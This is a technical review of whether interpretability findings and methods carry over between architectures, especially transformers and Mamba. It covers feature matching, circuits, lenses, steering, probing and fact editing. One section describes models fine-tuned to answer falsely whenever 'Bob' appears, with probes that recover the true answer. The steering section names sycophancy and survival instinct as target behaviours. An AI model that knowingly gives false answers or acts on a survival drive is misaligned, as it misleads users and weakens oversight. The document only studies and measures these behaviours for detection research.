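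Different architectures don't always score as similar under centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two networks' representations are. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that CKA scores for networks trained on the same task clustered by the type of recurrent architecture.

Two networks can also use the same algorithm and still have a low CKA score. Suppose both represent the 12 hours as points on a circle and add them by adding angles, but one uses 30 degrees per hour and the other uses 150. The CKA between their representations is exactly 0.

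High CKA scores can also mislead, particularly when there are few inputs. For two unrelated layers of p random neurons each, compared on n inputs, CKA is about p/(n + p), so 2,000 neurons and 800 inputs give a score of 0.71. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions than there are neurons, which usually makes the effect smaller, but a CKA score still means little without a baseline.

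### Networks that learn group operations

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on small networks, where they could hope to work out the whole algorithm. Their tasks came from group theory. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as some single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways to reorder five cards form a group. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the one that results from doing both.

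They proposed that a network solves the task in three steps:

1. It turns each of the two operations into a matrix.
2. It multiplies the matrices.
3. It gives the highest logit to the operation whose own matrix matches the product.

Most groups allow several suitable sets of matrices, called representations. For the clock, they correspond to different numbers of degrees per hour.

The analysis covered MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with four random initializations for each. Every network matched the algorithm. In the network studied most closely, which learned to reorder five cards, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the matrix product for the more important one raised the error from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

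However, across 50 random starts on the five-card task, networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues therefore took their results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Even the weak form depends on having identified the algorithm correctly, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputes the earlier account of it. Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the five-card experiment with the same architecture and found that almost every neuron received only a few distinct input values. The value depended on a simple property of the reordering, such as which card ended up in a certain position. They concluded that the network computes many such properties of the answer and combines them, instead of multiplying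 matrices.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier explanations had missed and used it to partly reconcile them. To test their explanation more strictly, they turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on the five-card task, and ran three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other networks, the new explanation may be incomplete or the networks may work differently.

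*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* studied modular addition, which is the clock task with larger numbers. It traced different circuits to one abstract algorithm and also found a pattern in how many rotation speeds a network learns. In transformers and in MLPs with learned embeddings, the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the size of the clock. But an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available speed, so the architecture affects which speeds a network learns.

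*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derived the shapes that these networks' representations should have. One supposedly distinct circuit arranges its inputs on a disc, which is a linear projection of the doughnut-shaped surface that another circuit uses. The paper concludes that universality probably holds for modular addition, even in the architectures that had served as counterexamples, but it studies no other task.

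### Neurons and sparse features in language models

In language models, individual neurons match poorly across networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starts, using activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models and averaged these values. They then subtracted a baseline, the same average computed after randomly rotating the other models' layers, which shows how well neurons would match if individual neurons had no special meaning. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

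By this standard, 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small were universal, compared with about 1.3% in both GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M. Most universal neurons had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma just before the current token, and one to medical text.

Gurnee and colleagues chose the most favourable conditions by comparing networks with the same architecture and training data. The 1–5% of neurons they matched is therefore a rough upper limit on what to expect between different architectures.

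Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of them stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions much more than zeroing all the others, with the largest effect in the first layer. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2's predictions hardly depend on about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough that researchers should replicate the result before relying on it.

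The low percentages don't show that the models learn different features, because two language models could represent the same things along different combinations of neurons, as networks A and B do. Researchers can look for these combinations with sparse autoencoders. Nandan and colleagues cite a study by Lan and colleagues that did this and found significant alignment between the features of different language models.

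Such a result needs the same two baselines as other SAE comparisons. One is how closely SAEs match when trained on the same model from different random initializations, and the other is how closely they match when trained on untrained models.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a broader version of universality. They proposed that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when their architectures, objectives and training data differ, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. If so, a finding about one large model should have a counterpart in other large models, whatever their architecture.

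Usama and Chang tested whether this similarity extends to reasoning. They gave 14 language models from eight families 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and used CKA to compare every pair of models. They split each model at its "decision" layer, the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

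The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). If similarity came from representing reality correctly, it would be expected to be higher on the solved problems. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones.

Usama and Chang conclude that language models encode their input in a common way but reason about it in different ways. They expect findings about input processing, such as those about induction heads, to carry over between architectures, but not findings about reasoning circuits in late layers.

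In the study's controls, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The score of 0.875 before the decision layer is therefore weak evidence that the models learned the same features, because untrained models scored almost as high. Usama and Chang acknowledge this and attribute much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture.

The CKA score of 0.274 is also hard to interpret. It is difficult to reconcile with another comparison in the study, which gives 0.917 for deep layers, and the clock example shows that a low CKA doesn't rule out a shared algorithm. All the models were transformers, so the study can't show what happens when the architecture changes more radically.

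Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model's answers would be correct. On other models, the classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. A feature can therefore be present in several models but have little effect on their behavior.

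Earlier evidence on the hypothesis that networks converge on similar representations is mixed. Braun and colleagues proved in 2025 that the similarity of two networks' representations can be entirely independent of the similarity of their behaviour. Another group found that overlap in data and tasks causes some of the convergence, which would mean that it reflects what the models trained on more than it reflects reality. Huang and colleagues supported the hypothesis by using linear maps between language models to transfer behaviour from one to another. This is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the receiving model can use the transferred information.

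### From universality to portable methods

The argument that universality makes interpretability methods portable needs three premises:

1. Networks with different architectures learn the same features and circuits when they train on similar data.
2. The method correctly identifies these features and circuits in the architecture it was made for.
3. The new architecture stores them in a form that the method can read.

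If all three hold, the method should also give correct explanations on the new architecture.

The studies above give only partial support to the claim that different architectures learn the same features and circuits. The evidence is strongest for small networks on mathematical tasks, where it mostly favours the weak form of the claim, and for low-level features in convolutional networks. Separate controls and interventions are needed to test whether a method identifies features correctly in its original architecture. Even if a new architecture learns the same features, it may not store them in a readable form.

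An interpretability method can fail to carry over even when two networks share features. The networks Li and colleagues studied represented much the same information but often divided it differently among their units. A researcher who labelled the units of one network and looked for units with the same labels in another would miss some of what they had in common. The problem is worse when the architectures differ. If Mamba and a transformer both learn to continue repeated sequences, a method that reads attention patterns still won't work on Mamba, which has no attention layers.

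A method can also work on networks whose features differ. To analyse a network that does modular addition, researchers apply a Fourier transform to its weights, which shows how much each rotation speed contributes. They then remove the speeds the network seems to use and check that its performance collapses. This works whichever speeds the network learned. Chughtai and colleagues extended the approach to other groups and applied it to both MLPs and transformers, although the learned representations varied from run to run. Their explanation is less secure for the five-card task, where it is disputed, than for modular addition, but the variation between runs did not cause the dispute.

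Strong universality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be portable, and it matters more for how much of a finding researchers can reuse. If the strong form holds, they could look up a known circuit and check that the new network has it. If only the weak form holds, they would know what kind of solution to look for but would have to measure each network's own version. Gurnee and colleagues add that if low-level details differ completely between models, automated methods make more sense than spending months working out those details by hand.

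## Features and circuits compared between transformers and Mamba

Mamba is a hard test for universality because it has no attention heads or separate MLPs, and no obvious counterparts to them. Researchers have compared the two architectures by matching sparse features and by looking in Mamba for circuits already known from transformers.

### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of blocks. For each token, a block goes through these steps:

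1. It multiplies the token's residual-stream vector by two matrices. One product goes to the convolution and the other becomes the gate.
2. A short convolution mixes the first product with those of the three previous tokens, using the same weights at every position. A nonlinear function called SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, then gives the input to the state, c_t.
3. The old state decays, and the block adds the new input to it.
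4. The block reads an output from the state.
5. It multiplies this output by the gate, entry by entry.
6. It multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream.

Leaving out a term that passes the input straight through, steps 3 and 4 in each channel are

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t c_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

A is learned and always negative, so the exponential exp(Δ_t A) is between 0 and 1. The block computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from the current input, so the current token influences what the block keeps, writes and reads. Suppose the state is a single number, currently 2, with A = −1 and B_t = c_t = 1. If the step size Δ_t is 0.1, the block keeps about 90% of the old state and adds 0.1, which gives 1.91. If Δ_t is 3, it keeps about 5% and adds 3, which gives 3.10.

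Information can therefore move between tokens in two ways. The convolution reaches back three tokens, and the state can reach back much further.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer, so their activations line up token by token. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They ran both models on one million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found its highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer.

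The average best correlation was 0.74. This number is hard to interpret alone because three things differ between the two sets of features: the random initialization of the SAE, the random initialization and data order of the language model, and the architecture. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two more comparisons. The average was 0.81 for two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, and 0.76 for SAEs from two Pythia models with different seeds. Changing only the SAE therefore lowers the correlation by 0.19 from a perfect 1, retraining the language model lowers it by about another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by about another 0.02.

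For the published version, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment under different conditions. The effect of changing the architecture was somewhat larger but still small.

| Text and models | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two SAEs on one Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SlimPajama | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
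| SlimPajama, TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| SlimPajama, models with 2.8 billion weights | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

These gaps may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because each Pythia feature had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia model. But matching from Mamba to Pythia gave a higher average on SlimPajama (0.74), despite fewer candidates. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple, low-level features.

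Raw neurons matched much less well. Comparing Pythia's MLP neurons with Mamba's activations after SiLU gave an average of about 0.3, and fewer than 15% of the neurons exceeded 0.4. The average is still above the random baseline of 0.08, so the neurons aren't completely unrelated, but comparing only neurons would greatly underestimate how much the models share.

The matched features also appeared in a similar order. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, and the best match for a Pythia feature was usually about twice as many layers into Mamba.

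### Why simple features match best

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba feature on OpenWebText. Features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features, simpler ones tended to have higher correlations. Features with correlations below 0.2 mostly had no clear interpretation.

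Complex features can share a theme but correlate weakly. In one pair, the Pythia feature responds to kinds of intellectual work, such as treatises and biographies, while the Mamba feature responds to long words connected with books, videos and events, and the two are most active on different examples. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that a feature exists in only one architecture, and the team could not identify any feature that exists in only one.

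Simple features may match well partly for reasons unrelated to learning. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produce many single-token features, so two untrained models that receive the same tokens might have many closely matching features. The random baseline in *Towards Universality*, about 0.2, used random features with the same sparsity, which rules out chance but not this effect. SAEs trained on untrained copies of Pythia and Mamba would show how much of the 0.74 depends on learning.

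This objection applies less to the comparison between seeds, because shared input should raise correlations between seeds as well as between architectures. That comparison supports the claim that, for features an SAE can find, switching from Pythia to Mamba changes the features only slightly more than retraining Pythia does. The evidence is weaker for complex features, because correlation measures their similarity poorly.

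### The claim that 99.98% of features align

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, from September 2026, makes the much stronger claim that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M. The comparison covers one middle layer of each model and uses 10 million tokens of Wikipedia.

The study compared features by their Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. A feature counts as active if its activation is above zero. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, the study kept the highest overlap with any of 32,768 Pythia features. These highest overlaps ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. The study called a Mamba feature aligned if its highest overlap exceeded 0.35, and 12,285 features met this threshold.

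An overlap of 0.35 is not especially high. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens reach it if they share 52, and they reach the study's maximum of 0.411 if they share about 58. The study took its threshold from the same distribution that it then used the threshold to describe. With a threshold of 0.5, no feature would have been aligned.

The study also has no random baseline, as its authors acknowledge. The overlap expected by chance depends on how often features are active, which the paper does not report. If a Mamba feature is active on 38% of tokens and a Pythia feature is active on every token, their overlap is 0.38 regardless of what either responds to. If most of the Mamba features were active about this often, nearly all the best overlaps would fall in a narrow band, as they did. This is only one possible explanation, but it is odd that no overlap exceeded 0.411 given how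 many near-perfect matches Wang and colleagues found.

The three features that fell below 0.35 don't clearly support the paper's account of divergence either. One is active on "External links" headings at the end of Wikipedia articles and has an overlap of 0.34 with its closest Pythia feature. If it is active only there, it is too rare for chance or an always-active Pythia feature to produce an overlap that high. It might therefore be a better match than many of the features the paper counts as aligned.

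Another Mamba feature responds to table timestamps, slashes in web addresses, hyphens and capital letters, while the matching Pythia feature responds only to the line break after a timestamp. The paper hypothesizes that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting. But the Mamba dictionary is less than half the size of Pythia's, which could also produce mixed features.

The study can show that every Mamba feature it examined overlaps moderately with some Pythia feature, but not that the features mean the same thing or that 99.98% is more than unrelated features would give. Shifting one model's activations by a random number of tokens and recomputing the overlaps would give a suitable baseline, because it keeps each feature equally common but breaks its connection to the text.

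### The induction circuit in Mamba

Transformers and Mamba could have perfectly matching features and still compute with them differently. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for Mamba's version of induction, in which a model continues [A][B]...[A] with [B].

They used path patching on random sequences in which the two As were 8 to 128 tokens apart. First they replaced each layer's state just before the second A with the state from a run in which B was a different token. In layer 17 this lowered the logit for B by 8 to 10, depending on the distance. In layer 20 it lowered the logit by at most about 2, and in most other layers it had almost no effect.

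Next they patched the input to layer 17's state at single positions. Patching it at B did nothing. Patching it at the token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17. Finally they patched what goes into the convolution, where both A and B turned out to matter. Put together, the circuit works like this:

1. At the token after B, layer 17's convolution combines information about A and B.
2. The block writes the combination into layer 17's state, which carries it forward through the text.
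3. At the second A, the block uses A to read B from the state, which raises B's logit.

| | Transformer | Mamba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What joins A and B | A previous-token head in an earlier layer | The convolution in layer 17 |
| Where this happens | At B | At the token after B |
| What stores the pair | The residual stream at B | Layer 17's state |
| What retrieves B | An induction head that attends to B | The reading step of the same layer |

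Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same algorithm, though they acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively. The conclusion is reasonable if the algorithm is described as joining a pair, storing it and looking it up, but the implementations differ considerably. A transformer normally needs two layers for induction, whereas a Mamba block already has a convolution in front of its state, so one layer can do the work of both, as in the one-layer transformers that Olsson and colleagues modified.

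### Writing one token late

Nobody has explained why Mamba waits until the token after B. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) use a circuit in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* to show that the architecture doesn't require it. They removed the decay, the gate and the nonlinear functions from a one-layer Mamba and kept a convolution that spans two tokens. In the simplest version, the state is a table with a column for each key and a row for each value. When the model reads "B 3", the convolution makes both tokens available at "3", and the block adds a 1 in column B, row 3. When B appears again, the block reads column B and gets 3.

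A practical model has to compress this table. Koren and colleagues showed that the number of entries in the state must grow in proportion to the number of stored facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. After training, the simplified model's weights had almost exactly the predicted structure, and recall failed completely without the convolution. This model could hardly have delayed writing to the state until the token after B, because its two-token convolution no longer covers A at that point. The usual four-token convolution makes this delay possible.

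The delay can mislead a researcher whose expectations come from transformers. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models to recall values from a list of key–value pairs. They corrupted the key, then restored the original activation between the two layers at one position and measured the probability of the correct answer.

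| | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

The transformer stored information about the key at the value, as induction requires, but Mamba apparently did not, so Arora and colleagues at first classed it as using a different mechanism. When they patched inside the layers, they found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key, one position after the value. The patching procedure itself worked on Mamba, but applying it at the position and component that made sense for a transformer had given a false negative.

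The circuit also depends on the task. Mamba without a convolution learned nothing useful on the first task, but on a second task, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, it gave the correct answer 93.4% probability. It used two-layer induction, storing the key at the value's position as transformers do. A description of Mamba's induction circuit therefore has to specify the task and the convolution width.

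### Identifying names in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a harder task in a model with 370 million weights and 48 layers. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone whose name the model must supply. The correct answer is "Lucas". The model completes such prompts correctly about 96% of the time. They used three names because two made the task too simple and gave misleading results.

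Patching the input to each layer and separately removing each layer's output both suggested that layers 0 and 39 were important. Another experiment tested which layers move relevant information between tokens. It fed corrupted data to every layer's convolution, which also corrupts the state that depends on it, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, but 82% of the sets did not include layer 0. Layer 0 therefore seems mostly to process each token without moving information between tokens.

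Patching separate parts of layer 39's convolution showed that it shifts names one position forward. Wang and colleagues later saw the same shift on this task in the smaller Mamba-130M. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used the shift to control the model's answer. For each name, they averaged the input to layer 39's state one token after the name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time, which is good evidence that the layer represents names as directions.

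The averages for the first three names in the prompt were interchangeable with each other, but much less so with the averages for the two names in the second sentence, which are repeats. Layer 39's convolution can't account for this difference. Its weight for the most distant token was always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code, so it reaches only two tokens back, which isn't far enough to distinguish a repeated name from a new one. Some earlier layer must already have passed on information about the first sentence.

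Automated methods also worked on Mamba. Edge attribution patching followed by ACDC produced a sparse graph that answered 88% of new prompts correctly. The explanation is still much less complete than the one for GPT-2 small, where researchers had assigned roles to seven classes of attention heads. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found a bottleneck at layer 39 and learned to manipulate it, but they left open what the earlier layers exchange and how the later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer. The step that rules out the repeated names is also unexplained.

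### A shared feature that arrives too late

Two models can represent the same property but differ in whether they can use it in time. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba models with 7 to 8 billion weights a name to look for, followed by a phone book. Mamba models do much worse than transformers on this task, even though a small state should be enough, because a model that already has the name could in principle ignore every other entry. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

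Yarden and colleagues traced the problem to the step size Δ, which controls how strongly a block writes each token into its state. They copied the values of Δ for the ten digits of the right number from a run with the mark into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to its level with the mark, and copying the values in the opposite direction removed the mark's benefit.

A simple classifier could reliably identify the requested entry from the residual stream after one or two layers with the mark, but only after nearly ten without it. In both cases Δ reflected this information only several layers later, after some of the layers that matter most for storing the number. An SAE might well find a feature for "this is the requested entry" in both Mamba and a transformer, and the two features might correlate almost perfectly. That correlation would not show that in Mamba the feature often comes too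 late to affect what the model stores.

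## Lenses, steering and fact editing on recurrent language models

Several interpretability methods for transformers use only the residual stream, which Mamba also has. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tried three of these methods on Mamba and two of the three on RWKV. RWKV is a recurrent language model whose layers alternate between mixing information across tokens and processing each token separately. The methods mostly worked without modification, although some had weaker effects than on transformers.

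### The tuned lens

The tuned lens estimates what a model would predict at an intermediate layer. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to that layer's vector h, whereas the tuned lens first transforms h into Ah + b. Each layer has its own A and b, trained to make the resulting predictions match the final layer's as closely as possible while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for three Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion weights and for a 3-billion-weight RWKV. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers.

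In Mamba's earliest layers, however, both lenses mostly returned the input token. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a vector that has changed little since the embedding still decodes to the token it came from. The RWKV and Pythia models in the comparison use separate matrices. Sharing a matrix has nothing to do with recurrence, so a transformer that shares one should show the same effect.

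### Steering with opposite examples

Contrastive activation addition changes a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its residual stream. To compute the vector, researchers pair each multiple-choice answer that shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy, with the answer that doesn't. They average the activations at the answer letter for each kind of answer, then subtract the average without the behaviour from the average with it. Adding a positive multiple of the vector should encourage the behaviour, and adding a negative multiple should discourage it.

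Paulo and colleagues tested steering on seven behaviours. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text, and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV with Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). It had almost no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. RWKV responded less than Llama, but more consistently across steering multipliers.

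These numbers probably overstate the method's effect. For each positive multiplier, the paper reports the layer with the highest probability of the behaviour, and for each negative one, the layer with the lowest. Choosing layers this way would produce an apparent effect in the intended direction even if steering only added noise. The vectors also differed in length between models, so the gap between 0.15 and 0.2 is only weak evidence about which architecture is easier to steer.

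A recurrent model can be steered through the compressed state it carries from token to token, as well as through its residual stream. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages for the state and added the result to it. This also changed behaviour, and steering both the state and the residual stream usually worked slightly better than steering either alone. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, possibly because steering the residual stream already changes the state.

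A practical advantage of steering through the state is that a single change can persist, whereas steering through the residual stream normally means adding the vector at every token. When the researchers added a "use French" vector to RWKV's state once, just before its reply, the model told a story about dogs in French.

### Recovering correct answers from models trained to give false ones

The third method uses "quirky" models, which researchers fine-tune to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They then train a linear probe to separate true from false answers, using activations from easy questions with Alice in the prompt, and test whether the probe still identifies the correct answer on hard questions with Bob in the prompt, where the model's output is often wrong.

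Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on 11 such tasks. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. A related detector, which flags prompts where the model behaves unusually, scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

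The main table greatly exaggerates Mamba's advantage over BTLM for a probe trained on contrasting pairs of answers. It lists 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for BTLM, but 0.52 is BTLM's score on the squaring task alone. BTLM's task-by-task results in the extended version, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), average 0.71.

The probes also failed on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On Mamba, they averaged 0.92 for sentiment but 0.50 for both modular addition and squaring. For modular addition, the probes had little to recover because the model's own answers scored only 0.59 on hard questions with Alice in the prompt. For squaring, those answers scored 0.77, so the model had some information that the probes missed. BTLM's probes failed on the same two tasks, which suggests that the architecture wasn't the cause.

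### Locating facts in Mamba

All three methods work without examining what happens inside a block. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) used causal tracing inside the blocks to find where a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba recalls facts.

Causal tracing is activation patching applied to factual recall. Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model predicts "basketball". Researchers replace the name with "Pelé", restore one activation from the original run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 originally, 0.1 after the swap and 0.45 after the restoration, restoring the activation recovers half of the lost probability.

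Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject in early to middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier work had found the same two sites in GPT models. In a transformer, MLP outputs matter at the first site and attention outputs at the second. The output of Mamba's state, like attention output, had a strong effect only at the second site, but no Mamba component was specific to the first. The gate came closest, though its effect there was very weak.

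Some facts can also be read out with a linear function. For each relation, such as the sport a person plays, Sen Sharma and colleagues fitted one function on five examples and used it in place of the rest of the model's computation. These functions gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in a Pythia model of the same size.

### Editing facts

ROME, or rank-one model editing, changes a fact by changing one weight matrix W. It treats W as a memory that maps a key k, which represents the subject, to a value. Gradient descent finds a new value v that makes the model give a chosen false answer, for example that Emmanuel Macron is the President of England. In its simplest form, the edit adds

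Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

so that (W + Δ)k = v. If W leaves vectors unchanged, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2), the edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 2) but still leaves (0, 1) alone. Keys at right angles to k are unaffected, which is why an edit can change one fact without changing others. The full method also takes into account which keys are common.

To change a fact in a transformer, researchers edit the output matrix of an MLP. Mamba has no MLPs, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tested edits to each of its block's three main matrices on 2,000 facts: the one that feeds the convolution and state, the one that produces the gate, and the output matrix, which writes to the residual stream. Each could store new facts at a range of early to middle layers, but the output matrix worked best. Edits to the first matrix often failed on reworded prompts when made in early layers, and edits to the gate matrix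 suddenly stopped working at some middle layers.

The editing procedure therefore carried over, but researchers had to search again for where to apply it. A successful edit is also weak evidence about where the model originally stored the fact. Edits worked in all three matrices, and earlier work on transformers had found that the best place to edit isn't necessarily the one that patching identifies.

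In a transformer, researchers can block information from one token to another by setting an attention weight to zero. Mamba has no exact equivalent. Its convolution spreads each token's information over the next three positions before it reaches the state, and the nonlinear function that follows makes it hard to subtract one token's share. When Sen Sharma and colleagues removed only a token's direct contribution, the model could often still use that token. They instead replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average, which hides that token from all later ones.

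### Hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that a state-space layer implicitly computes something like an attention matrix. Take a state that is a single number, starting at zero. At each token the layer keeps a fraction a_t of the old state, adds the input x_t times b_t, and multiplies the result by C_t to get the output y_t. Over three tokens, the state is

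h₁ = b₁x₁

h₂ = a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

h₃ = a₃a₂b₁x₁ + a₃b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Multiplying each line by its C_t gives the outputs, whose coefficients form a matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | C₁b₁ | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | C₂a₂b₁ | C₂b₂ | 0 |
| y₃ | C₃a₃a₂b₁ | C₃a₃b₂ | C₃b₃ |

Each row shows how much one output draws on each token so far. If every b and C is 1, with a₂ = 0.9 and a₃ = 0.5, the last row is 0.45, 0.5 and 1. Lowering a₃ to 0.1 changes that row to 0.09, 0.1 and 1.

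The ratio between the first two entries stays at 0.9 because it depends only on a₂, b₁ and b₂. The third token can cause both earlier tokens to be discarded, but it can't keep one and discard the other, whereas an attention head could. Real Mamba layers don't have this restriction because each channel has several state entries, which decay at different rates and which C_t can weight differently. The matrix entries can also be negative, and the rows need not sum to one.

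Ali and colleagues' matrix covers only the state. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) multiplied in the convolution, activation function and gate, and derived similar matrices for RWKV and other recurrent models. They tested the matrices on image classifiers by masking pixels in order of estimated relevance and averaging the accuracy as more were masked. They also checked whether the resulting maps picked out the object in each image.

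| Attribution based on | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba, state only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7% |
| Mamba, unified matrix | 11.4 | 51.3 | 79.6% |
| Vision transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same model. Most of the improvement came from the convolution and the gate. Removing the convolution lowered the share of correct pixels to 70.0%, while removing the activation function had little effect. The gains were smaller on language models, at about 2% on one masking test and 10% to 13% on another.

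### What the matrix leaves out

Like an attention map, a hidden attention matrix shows where information came from on one input but not why. The layer computes every a, b and C from the tokens. Suppose the second token writes nothing (b₂ = 0) but nearly erases the state (a₂ = 0.01), and the third keeps the whole state. The last row is then 0.01, 0 and 1. The matrix shows no influence from the second token on the output, even though that token is why the first token has so little influence.

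*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) argues that attention-based explanations of Mamba inherit the known unreliability of attention maps. It instead traces the output backwards through the network, keeping the total relevance constant from layer to layer. To do this it treats a, b and C as constants, so it also leaves the erasure unexplained. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) uses rules that account for the kind of interactions this ignores, and reports significantly more faithful explanations than MambaLRP's for two vision models.

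A hidden matrix is also harder to read than an attention map. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba produces about a thousand times as many matrices as a transformer, so researchers have to combine them, and a simple average ignores how much information each channel moves. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) instead adds up each token's contribution across all channels before measuring its size. Pitorro and Treviso tested the method on translation, where it is roughly known which source word each output word should come from. Error rates for the best layer were 0.35 to 0.52, compared with 0.69 to 0.85 for the state-only matrix. They didn't test the unified version, which might have done better.

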